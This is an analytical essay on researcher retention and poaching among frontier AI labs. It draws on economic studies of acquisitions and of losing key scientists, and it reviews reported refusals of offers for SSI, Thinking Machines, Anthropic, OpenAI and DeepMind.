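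These ratios depend on hiring as much as on leaving, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that staff are more loyal. If two labs with 1,000 researchers each lose 100 in a year, researchers at both are equally likely to leave. But if one lab doubles in size that year, it has to hire 1,100 people and its ratio is 11. If the other grows by 10%, it hires 200 and its ratio is 2.

A little algebra recovers the exit rate. Suppose a lab starts the year with N people, hires A and loses D. Its growth rate g is (A − D)/N and its ratio r is A/D. Replacing A with r × D gives g = D × (r − 1)/N, so

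D/N = g/(r − 1).

The exit rate is therefore the growth rate divided by the ratio minus one. Zeki puts yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. The formula gives yearly exit rates of about 7%, 21% and 27%. Anthropic's ratio is eleven times DeepMind's, but DeepMind's implied exit rate is less than four times Anthropic's.

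| Lab | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Implied yearly loss of recruits | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth since 2022 (Zeki) | Implied yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 27% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 20% | 3 (2025) | – | – |

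These exit rates are rough because the growth figures are averages since 2022, while the ratios cover a single year or quarter. DeepMind's rate is the least certain, since the formula is very sensitive to the ratio when it is near 1. A ratio of 3 would halve the rate to 13.5%, and the 2023 ratio of 12 would cut it to 2.5%. DeepMind was probably also growing more slowly than 27% a year by the time it was hiring only two people for each one who left. If its growth had slowed to 10%, its exit rate would also be 10%.

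The formula also divides by headcount at the start of the year, although a lab that grows by 152% has far more people who could leave by the end. Dividing by the average of the starting and ending headcounts lowers the rates to about 4% for Anthropic, 14% for OpenAI and 24% for DeepMind.

Both sources show OpenAI losing people considerably faster than Anthropic, which is the most reliable finding here. They disagree about DeepMind, which ranks near the top in SignalFire's data and last in Zeki's. DeepMind's position may have worsened after 2024, as the falling ratio suggests, but the sources cover different periods, which could account for much of the difference.

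Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's study, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Nolan also reports a "net loss" in large language models and multimodal systems, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them and only 15.6% of joiners did. But those are shares of two groups of different sizes. At two arrivals per departure, every 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists, and the 200 people who joined would include about 31. DeepMind would then have more specialists than before, even if the ones it lost were more experienced. Overall figures can also hide heavy losses from one team. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, have left.

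### Staff who arrive through an acquisition

When a lab buys a whole company, it gets employees who never chose to work for it. J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* (2019) uses US payroll records to measure how long such employees stay. Kim studied 3,700 high-tech start-ups bought between 1990 and 2011. He compared 230,000 of their employees with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired directly in the same year, and matched workers across the two groups by earnings, age and gender. In the first year, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of similar direct hires. The gap then narrowed, and over three years the acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave.

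Kim left out founders and the earliest employees, who might have had a say in the sale. He also left out the roughly 10% of acquired workers who never properly joined the buyer, so the full loss was presumably larger.

His explanation is that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, did not get to pick an employer that suits them. To test this, he looked at where people who left each start-up before its sale went next. If most had joined other young companies, the start-up probably attracted people who dislike large employers. Acquired workers from the quarter of start-ups whose earlier leavers were most inclined to join young companies were about 12 percentage points more likely to leave within three years than those from the quarter whose earlier leavers were least inclined to.

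The payroll records can't show whether the buyer dismissed the acquired workers who left. This matters because *Startup Acquisitions* predicts more layoffs among acquired staff when buyers hoard talent. Kim found that acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left, which is some evidence against mass dismissals. The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), adds that the gap in departure rates was smaller for people who had worked at the start-up for longer, for teams whose founders stayed and for start-ups that the buyer kept as separate units.

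Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a similar result from more than 30 million résumés. They covered two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies, and compared each acquired employee with a similar person the same buyer hired directly that year. The acquired employees left at a "much higher rate", and the difference was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees. In an interview for Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart suggested that, besides poor fit, many acquired employees owned shares in the start-up and the sale gave them enough money to leave.

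Biotechnology is a closer match for AI research, because much of a biotech firm's value lies in what its scientists know. Verginer, Parisi and colleagues (2022) studied 48 acquisitions from the 1990s in *The Impact of Acquisitions on Inventors' Turnover in the Biotechnology Industry*. They paired 1,112 inventors at the acquired firms with 1,112 similar inventors at firms that were not acquired, and measured how each group's behaviour changed after the acquisition date. Among inventors who kept filing patents, those at acquired firms became 19.8 percentage points less likely to stay over the next four years than their counterparts. Without the comparison group, the estimate would have been 33 points, because inventors at the other firms were also leaving.

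A larger follow-up found a smaller effect. Verginer and Riccaboni (2025), in *The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity*, followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions and estimated that turnover rose by 13.5% in the five years afterwards. Their measure counts anyone who stops filing patents for the firm as having left, including people who move into management. They also found that patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, fell by 35%. The fall was larger among the inventors who stayed, so a buyer can keep a team and still lose much of its output.

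Some of this knowledge goes to competitors and some drops out of research altogether. Using European pharmaceutical patents, Ornaghi and Cassi estimate in *Acquisitions, Inventors' Turnover, and Innovation* that an acquisition raises the share of the target's inventors who stop patenting by 6 to 15 percentage points, on top of those who move to other laboratories. Some leave because the buyer shuts their workplace. ProMarket's *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (2026) gives the example of Wellcome's research site at Beckenham, where roughly 1,500 scientists and other staff worked until Glaxo bought the company and closed the site.

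A 2019 paper by Loh, Khashabi and colleagues examined employee exits after acquisitions in the US video game industry. *Startup Acquisitions* cites it and Kim's work for two possible causes of such exits, a preference for working at start-ups and a poor fit with the buyer's plans.

One older study seems to contradict the rest. In a sample of roughly 100 acqui-hires between 2009 and 2013, which Kim's draft attributes to Chatterji and Patro, about 90% of the acquired engineers stayed for at least a year, close to the 88% of ordinary hires who stayed in Kim's data. The buyers in these deals mainly wanted the engineers, so they had good reason to pay them to stay, whereas Kim's sample includes start-ups bought for their products or customers.

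A frontier lab that buys a smaller one probably falls somewhere between these cases. It wants the researchers and can afford to reward them for staying. But people who left a large lab to join a start-up have already shown the preference that made acquired workers more likely to leave in Kim's study. At his average rates, a buyer would lose 17 people from an acquired team of 50 in the first year, compared with 6 of 50 ordinary hires. By Kim's reasoning, licence-and-hire deals should keep more people, because each person has to accept a job with the buyer and the founders usually move too.

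### Talent flows and the value of firms

Hiring from strong competitors may benefit a firm beyond adding staff. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tested this with a database of about 535 million employment records. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and counted the workers who left such jobs for another firm between 2010 and 2022. They then ranked firms with PageRank, which gives high scores to firms that hire from other high-scoring firms.

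When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, investors valued the firm about 2.3% more the following year, after allowing for its assets and the size of its AI workforce. Li and colleagues also looked at 136 firms whose rank jumped sharply between 2013 and 2019. Afterwards, these firms were worth about 10% more than similar firms without a jump, although the margin of error runs from under 1% to about 21%. Their revenue rose too, but the evidence of higher earnings was weaker.

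This doesn't establish that hiring made the firms more valuable because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a firm with improving prospects may attract both researchers and investors. The study also provides little direct evidence about frontier labs. It covers only listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic in those years, and it treats DeepMind as part of Alphabet. It stops in 2022 because the records of job moves are less complete after that.

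Its findings on competition are more useful here. The 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers made 56% of AI hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. But the leading firms kept changing. In the United States, about 27% of the most central firms in the network for AI workers dropped out of that group each year, compared with about 10% in the network for other workers. DeepMind's recent record in its home region looks similar. It made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26.

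### Does high retention show attachment to a mission?

Nolan's 2025 article suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety has attracted some leading engineers. One example is Jan Leike, who moved there from OpenAI in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's high retention to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, a culture of intellectual debate and the popularity of Claude among developers, and doesn't mention safety.

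Comparing the four companies gives the mission explanation little support. OpenAI is also safety-focused, but its retention rate was close to that of Meta, which is not. DeepMind, a borderline case, kept almost as many recruits as Anthropic. A defender of the mission explanation could reply that a stated purpose only keeps people who think their employer means it, and that many at OpenAI had stopped thinking so by 2024. Leike's departure is consistent with that. But one could explain any lab's losses this way unless someone measures what staff believed before they left.

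Commitment to a mission can even make staff more likely to leave. An employee who mainly wants her shares to vest may stay at a lab she thinks is neglecting safety, but a colleague who cares more about safety than about her employer will leave. Anthropic's founders reportedly left OpenAI over concerns of this kind.

Rising share prices are a strong rival explanation. Suppose a recruit receives shares worth $400,000 that vest over four years, and the company's value rises fivefold by the end of her second year. Her unvested half is now worth $1 million, so a competitor has to offer more than twice her original grant just to replace what she would forfeit. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan in 2026 that one reason people were leaving was to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before their expected stock-market listings. But OpenAI could also offer such shares, and it kept fewer of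 its recruits than Anthropic did. Money may therefore explain much of why people stay at Anthropic, but not the difference between the two labs.

Anthropic's youth affects Zeki's ratio more than SignalFire's retention rate. At 152% growth, at least 60% of year-end staff would have joined that year, and few people leave a job that quickly. SignalFire's two-year rate avoids this problem because it compares people after the same length of service. Youth could still affect that rate indirectly, since an early recruit at a small company tends to have a larger stake and more influence than someone who joins a company of thousands.

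The effect of a lab's mission is hardest to separate from the effect of the kind of people it recruits. Anyone who joined Anthropic in 2022 chose a little-known company over famous ones. They may have cared unusually strongly about safety, or they may have been good at judging where they would be happy. SignalFire has since put Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 95%, which suggests that the company mostly makes offers to people who already want to work there. If the mission improves retention mainly by attracting people who care about it, retention could fall as the company grows and hires more people who care less.

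The labs hold the records that could separate these explanations. They could compare safety researchers with, say, accountants at the same lab whose unvested shares are worth about the same. If people stay for the mission, the safety researchers should stay longer and turn down larger outside offers. The labs could also look at when people leave. People who stay for money should leave soon after their shares vest or they get a chance to sell, while people who stay for the mission should leave after the lab weakens a safety promise. A long fall in the share price would be another good test, because it would remove much of the financial reason to stay.

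Outsiders could adapt Kim's method to count how many people leaving each lab join other safety-focused organisations, or take a pay cut to work at a university or charity. The DeepMind figures are a modest start, and they provide little support for the mission explanation. Anthropic was the most common destination, but Meta, which was making large cash offers, attracted nearly as many people.

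## What studies of sudden losses show about research after a key person goes

Employment records can show that a lab lost a researcher, but not how much its research suffered. Comparing her team's output before and after she left can mislead, because people often leave when a project is already going badly. Suppose a team's output is about to fall from 100 to 80 anyway, and its leader sees this coming and resigns. If output then falls to 75, the comparison attributes the whole drop of 25 to her departure, which caused only 5 of it. Poaching can produce the opposite error, since rivals tend to go after teams that are doing well. If a team on course to rise from 100 to 130 loses its leader and reaches only 110, the comparison shows a gain of 10, even though the departure lowered output by 20.

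Economists have tried to get round this by studying losses unrelated to how the work was going, such as unexpected deaths and political purges. Like the studies of acquired staff, these studies use a comparison group, made up of similar people who didn't lose a colleague.

### Losing a collaborator

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still doing research. They excluded another 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. They followed 5,267 of the stars' co-authors, all faculty at US medical schools, and matched nearly all of them with similar co-authors of stars who were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to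 become clear, and output didn't recover.

The average star had 47 of these co-authors. If each lost 5–8% of their output, the combined loss was roughly the output of two to four co-authors, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded from the pattern of losses that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Those who worked on the topics most similar to the star's had an additional loss of about 12%. Co-authors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere. The star's closest and most recent collaborators did only slightly worse than the others, by a margin that chance could explain, though they should have suffered most if the teams had mainly been missing the star's skills. Co-authors of stars with ties to the funding panels didn't lose more either, as they should have if the stars had mainly helped people get grants.

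Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied how the death of an ordinary inventor affected their co-inventors. They identified 4,714 inventors in US tax and patent records who had died at 60 or younger. They paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had filed the same number of patent applications, and compared the two groups' co-inventors. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors were earning about 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent output, weighted by later citations, was 15% lower.

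People lost considerably more if they had worked with the dead inventor for longer, more recently or on a larger share of their patents. Their patenting fell by about 9% on average over the years after the death, but their patenting without the dead inventor fell by only about 3%, so most of the loss was in joint work. Jaravel and colleagues argue that people learn to work well together over years and can't quickly rebuild that with someone new.

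Inventors at the same firm who had never patented with the person who died did no worse afterwards. If anything, they patented slightly more, perhaps because the death opened up a promotion or freed some resources. This suggests that when one person leaves a lab, the damage falls mostly on a few close collaborators.

The two studies differ on whether close collaborators suffer more. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that ideas may spread from a star even to people who seldom work with her, though most of the losses in their own data didn't involve stars. The leader of a research team is probably both a source of ideas and a close collaborator, so her team could lose both.

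### Losing part of a department

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" scientists in 1933. Some university departments lost more than 60% of their staff, while others lost nobody. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians but none of its physicists. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) measured the output of German and Austrian physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, and compared the effect of the dismissals with that of Allied bombing.

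Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its facilities to bombs lowered it by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing a scientist from the top 5% lowered long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing any scientist.

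Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed scientists at German universities up to 1938 and found no sign that losing local colleagues, even very good ones, made those who stayed less productive. Co-authors were an exception. Jaravel and colleagues cite his estimates that losing one of average quality cut a scientist's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

Waldinger estimates that the affected departments published 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980, a reduction of about a third. That is roughly eight times the 1,181 papers that the dismissed scientists had produced. If most of the remaining staff worked as well as before, the decline must have had other causes. The departments had become smaller, which explains some of it, but a key reason was that departments that had lost their best people went on to hire weaker ones.

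The losses also affected students. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the expulsion of mathematics professors to estimate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in a department's faculty raised a PhD student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points.

Something similar could happen at an AI lab, because researchers choose employers partly for the people they would work with. When a lab loses a famous scientist, the main harm may be that good candidates later decide not to join. But a lab with billions of dollars can presumably repair its hiring much faster than a German university could in the 1930s and 1940s.

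### When outsiders move in

The effect of a loss can look quite different when measured across a whole field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, about two-fifths of them suddenly. They used software that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

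After a star died, her collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with her published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so for every 100 papers, the subfield lost about two from them and gained about eight from everyone else. The estimated overall increase was about 5%, but the margin of error includes no change. These counts exclude the star's own papers.

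The additional papers were often important. Non-collaborators' output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while their output in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before and who drew on different earlier research.

The stars probably hadn't blocked outsiders on purpose. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on a federal grant panel and another three edited journals. Entry was strongest where the star had been most eminent, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders seem to have entered where the star's collaborators formed a close-knit group or received much of the funding.

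Losing a key researcher can therefore help a field even when it hurts the researcher's team. An approach to AI safety that one person has dominated may also benefit when that person leaves. But outsiders can only continue the work if they can read what has already been done and have the means to build on it. A biologist can move into a dead rival's topic with an ordinary grant, whereas someone who wants to study a lab's unreleased models needs the lab's permission.

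### AI professors who left for industry

Professors who leave a university for a company are a closer parallel to poached researchers, because they keep working. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left between 2004 and 2018. Jin had earlier described the outflow as growing exponentially since 2010, according to Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for the loss of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

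Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that founders had learned less about AI. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, which describes an early draft of the research, adds that PhD students were the worst affected.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from deaths, because the professors chose when to leave. A declining university might lose its professors and its most ambitious applicants at the same time. However, Gofman and Jin report further tests that make it unlikely that trouble at the university or in its city explains the result. Start-ups are also a narrow measure of what students achieve, because a graduate who joins a frontier lab instead of founding a company counts as a loss.

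Outsiders can't easily see what such people achieve after they move. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues compared AI researchers who went into industry with similar ones who stayed in universities in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). The movers' citations rose at first, but the gain shrank the longer they spent in industry. Jurowetzki and colleagues see this as a sign that AI knowledge is becoming private. Citations can't show whether the movers achieved less or just published less of their work.

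### How far the results carry over to labs

The studies of deaths measure only what the old team loses, but a lab that poaches a researcher also gains her work. If her move cuts her old lab's output from 100 to 90 and raises the rival's from 100 to 110, the gap between them is 20, twice the loss that a study of the old lab alone would find.

The scientists who fled Nazi Germany are the nearest historical parallel. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* that patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigré chemists' research fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The increase came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to those fields, not from higher productivity among inventors already there. A lab that hires a leading safety researcher might likewise benefit most from the people who follow her into the subject. If the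 lab uses her methods, the loss to her old employer needn't make AI development as a whole less safe.

Poaching can also take several people at once. Baghai, Silva and Ye studied inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Those who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterwards, but team members who moved to a new firm together became more productive. A lab that hires a whole group therefore gains working relationships that are hard to rebuild, and the old lab loses them. The studies of single deaths probably understate the damage of losing a group.

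Other differences make a departure less harmful than a death. Someone who resigns may have time to hand over her work, and her code, experimental records and trained models stay behind. On a large team, someone else is also more likely to understand what she was doing. Most of the patents in Jaravel and colleagues' data came from individuals or small teams. Azoulay and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper against applying their results to "big science" such as particle physics, where expensive equipment draws a field into a few very large teams. A frontier lab resembles particle physics in that respect more than it does the medical-school laboratories they studied.

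AI systems now do much of the engineering at these labs, which could make losing a key researcher either less or more damaging. A system that can read a departed colleague's code and rerun her experiments makes her technical skills easier to replace. But if experiments take less work to run, more depends on choosing the right ones. A researcher whose judgement once guided five engineers may now guide hundreds of AI agents, so a successor with worse judgement would waste far more work. The studies of deaths use records that end in 2012 or earlier, so they can't show which effect is larger.

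### A small safety team that loses its leader

Suppose a safety team of ten loses its leader, and the other nine each become 5–15% less productive, which is roughly the range in the studies of collaborators. Their combined loss equals the work of about half a person to one and a half people. If the leader did as much work as an ordinary researcher, the team now does the work of about eight people instead of ten. That is a serious loss, but the team could survive it. If a team breaks up soon afterwards, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did in 2024, the loss of the leader's ideas is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Further resignations or a management decision seem more likely causes.

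This estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, and the greatest uncertainty is about resources. The professors in these studies often had their own laboratories and grants, which they kept when a collaborator died. A safety team depends on executives for computing power, and its leader may be the one who persuades them to provide it. So the finding that a star's funding connections hardly mattered is probably the least likely to hold inside a company.

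It is safer to predict that the people who worked most closely with the leader should lose the most, and that the team's long-run output should depend heavily on whether the lab can recruit someone equally good. The effects may also appear sooner than they did in medicine. Jaravel and colleagues found that the decline was much less gradual in technologies where inventors quickly build on one another's patents, and AI research moves faster than most fields.

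## Reported refusals: offers that founders and boards turned down

Founders rarely say publicly why they turned down a buyer, and those who do usually give only a sentence or two. Researchers who interviewed founders learned more, but they studied ordinary technology companies, not frontier labs.

### What founders told researchers

Melissa Graebner and Kathleen Eisenhardt's *The Seller's Side of the Story* (2004) examines when the leaders of 12 technology ventures became willing to sell, and to whom. Price mattered, but leaders also grew interested in a sale when the company faced a hard but normal hurdle, such as finding a new chief executive or raising another funding round. Some also had personal reasons, such as an earlier company that had failed or friends who had invested in this one. They preferred buyers whose business complemented theirs and whose people they got on with.

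If AI labs are similar, a founder is least likely to sell just after raising a lot of money, whatever she thinks about safety.

Graebner (2009), in *Caveat venditor*, studied trust between buyers and sellers of start-ups. A *New York Times* item listed on ExpertFile's *Melissa Graebner* gives the sample as 12 start-ups and eight buyers. Each side often misjudged whether the other was trustworthy. Buyers were less trusting and more likely to deceive, and several did much more than bluff about price. According to UT News' *McCombs professor discovers buyers are less trusting than sellers* (2009), they misled sellers about layoffs, changes of strategy and senior managers' roles after the deal.

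A safety-minded founder would want promises on those subjects. Graebner argues that founders who choose a buyer because they trust it become more vulnerable, presumably because they check less and ask for less in writing. Distrust of a bidder can therefore be a good reason to refuse.

Talks can also fail after both sides have agreed that a deal makes sense. In *Overcoming Buyer-Seller Tensions in the Pre-Acquisition Process*, Shankar, Rasmussen and colleagues (2023) studied nine acquisitions of university spin-offs and found a different tension at each of three stages. The parties first had to settle whether their strategies fitted, then whether they believed they would gain from combining, and finally how to structure the deal.

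Studies this small can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. They also rely on people's accounts of their own decisions, a weakness shared by nearly all the evidence about AI labs.

### Safe Superintelligence and Meta

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI (Hetzner, 2024). In September 2024 the company raised $1 billion from investors including NFDG, a venture fund that Gross ran with Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. In its next round, in April 2025, SSI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* (2025). It then had about two dozen employees and no product, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever rejected Meta’s bid for his $32B startup*.

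News of Meta's bid came out in June. CNBC, in a report reproduced by OODA Loop, cited unnamed sources as saying that Sutskever had refused both to sell the company and to take a job at Meta. Hemmadi (2025), citing *The Information*, adds in *Meta tried to buy Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO* that Meta was by then talking to Gross and Friedman about hiring them and buying out their fund.

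None of these reports gives a price for Meta's bid. The $32 billion in the headlines is SSI's valuation in its April funding round. At that price, Meta would have paid more than $1 billion per employee.

Sutskever confirmed the main facts in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said Meta made its offer while SSI was raising money at that valuation. He also said that Gross "in some sense said yes" and was the only person from SSI to join Meta.

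In his July 2025 message on the Safe Superintelligence website, Ilya Sutskever explained the refusal only by writing that the company wanted to finish its work and that "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." He didn't write that Meta would be careless or that he wanted to keep control of safety decisions. CTech concluded that the refusal "was about independence", but this was the reporter's inference.

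The promise SSI made at its launch about commercial pressure is better evidence of a safety motive. It came a year before anyone reported a bid, so Sutskever didn't invent the concern to justify turning Meta down.

Gross left on 29 June. The message said that his time at SSI had been "winding down", so it is unclear whether he would have left without Meta's offer. In a farewell post that appears in CTech's *I expect miracles*, he praised the team and predicted a bright future for the company. Reuters' *Sutskever to lead Safe Superintelligence after Meta poaches CEO Gross* cited sources who said he would run Meta's AI products division. Meta also reportedly took a stake in NFDG, which had invested in SSI. Meta may therefore have gained a small indirect interest in the company that had refused it, although Globes reported that the future of the fund's existing investments was unclear.

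Levy became president. The technical team had always reported to Sutskever, so Gross's departure probably harmed SSI's research much less than losing Sutskever would have.

It didn't put off investors either. Before Nvidia invested in July 2026, it examined research that SSI shows to almost nobody (NVIDIA, 2026). The deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's future hardware. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives the usual figure of $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg for "multiple billions" and still gives SSI's valuation as $32 billion. Nobody has reported the valuation at which Nvidia invested.

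By August 2026 SSI had more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said then that SSI's first model was days away. In October, however, Singh mentioned a product from Thinking Machines but none from SSI.

### Thinking Machines Lab and Meta

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked Mira Murati about buying her company, Thinking Machines, and that she had refused. Meta also made offers to her staff. Mint, citing *Wired*, reports that these ranged from $200 million to $1 billion per person and that every recipient refused. Meta disputed the details and told *Wired* it had made offers to only a handful of people. Mint also reports that Murati turned down $1 billion to start her company,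 but she had founded it months before Meta began this round of hiring, so this is probably a garbled account of one of the staff offers.

Murati didn't explain her refusal publicly. Her staff may have been attached to the company, but money alone could explain their refusals. A researcher who owned 1% of the company would have held a stake worth $120 million in July 2025, when investors valued it at $12 billion, and $500 million at the $50 billion valuation it was discussing with investors late that year. If the researcher expected the company either to reach $50 billion or to fail completely, a $200 million offer would have been worth taking only if they put the chance of success below 40%.

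With odds like these, a small loss of confidence or a somewhat better offer can reverse the decision. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that at least two other researchers were leaving that week.

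The two companies agree that Murati dismissed Zoph but disagree about why. Murati wrote publicly only that the company had "parted ways" with him, but she told staff it was for "unethical conduct", according to the publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo to her staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. She had also said that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", so OpenAI was recruiting him before that Monday. Neither account rules out the other. Each company had an interest in its own version, and neither has published evidence that would settle the matter.

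A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were more about money than anything else. Some staff had also been frustrated that the company had no clear product plan, though it had since fixed this. The same person suspected that Simo wanted to damage Murati's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. That would be close to the motive of removing a competitor, which the talent-hoarding model leaves out, but the evidence for it is one anonymous person's guess.

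In August 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave. She said that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Within days, according to Axios, *The Information* reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to develop better ones. A narrower job at a larger company is consistent with the reason she gave.

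By then Thinking Machines had a computing deal of its own. NVIDIA had invested in the company and agreed to supply at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, but the first were not due until early 2027.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic. *The Information* reported at the time that the board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about running OpenAI and combining the two companies, and that he had declined.

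Sutskever was one of those directors, and in October 2025 he described the talks under oath in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he didn't know which side had contacted the other first. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have merged with OpenAI and taken over its leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive. The proposal went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

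Some of the reasons are easy to guess. Amazon had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, while OpenAI depended on Microsoft. OpenAI's board also couldn't promise that its staff would come with the deal, and nearly all of them threatened within days to follow Altman to Microsoft. In Shankar and colleagues' terms, the talks seem to have failed over the structure of the deal, although the companies may never have got far enough to test anything else.

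In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors made a much more public offer of $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Altman replied on social media by offering to buy Twitter for a tenth of that. Two days later, Musk's lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the bid if the board stopped converting OpenAI into a for-profit company. The board, which included Altman, then unanimously rejected the bid. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale and called the offer an attempt to disrupt a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer wrote that the bid was not in the interests of OpenAI's mission and, given the new condition, was not really a bid.

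Musk had a motive for bidding even if he expected to lose. OpenAI was planning to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, and a public offer of $97.4 billion made it harder to argue that a much smaller sum was fair.

DeepMind's founders held talks with Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 but sold the company to Google in January 2014. *The Information* reported that month that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. According to two later histories by journalists, Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) and Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), Facebook's offer would have made the founders richer, but Mark Zuckerberg refused to accept such a board. Demis Hassabis also found that he had little in common with Zuckerberg, and has told interviewers that Google's resources would let him do research instead of raising money.

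| Company | Bidder | Who decided | Reason given | Source of the reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, 2025 | Meta | Sutskever | To finish its work; it had the computing power and team it needed | His message to staff and investors | Gross joined Meta; Nvidia invested a year later |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | Meta | Murati for the company; each employee for their own offer | None in public | – | Four co-founders left within a year |
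| Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Anthropic's leaders | Practical obstacles | Sutskever's sworn testimony | Altman returned; both companies stayed separate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Musk and investors | The nonprofit's board | Its mission; the bid was an attempt to disrupt a rival | The chair's statement and a lawyer's letter | OpenAI restructured, with the nonprofit still in control |
| DeepMind, 2013–14 | Facebook | The founders | An ethics board; Google's resources | Later books and interviews | Google bought the company |

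These refusals became public in unusual ways. Reporters learned of the SSI bid while covering Meta's attempt to hire Gross, and of the approach to Murati while covering offers to her staff. The Anthropic talks leaked during a crisis and came up again in a lawsuit. Musk announced his bid himself. Facebook's interest in DeepMind was news because Google had just bought the company. When a founder turns down a buyer who then drops the matter, the refusal probably never becomes public.

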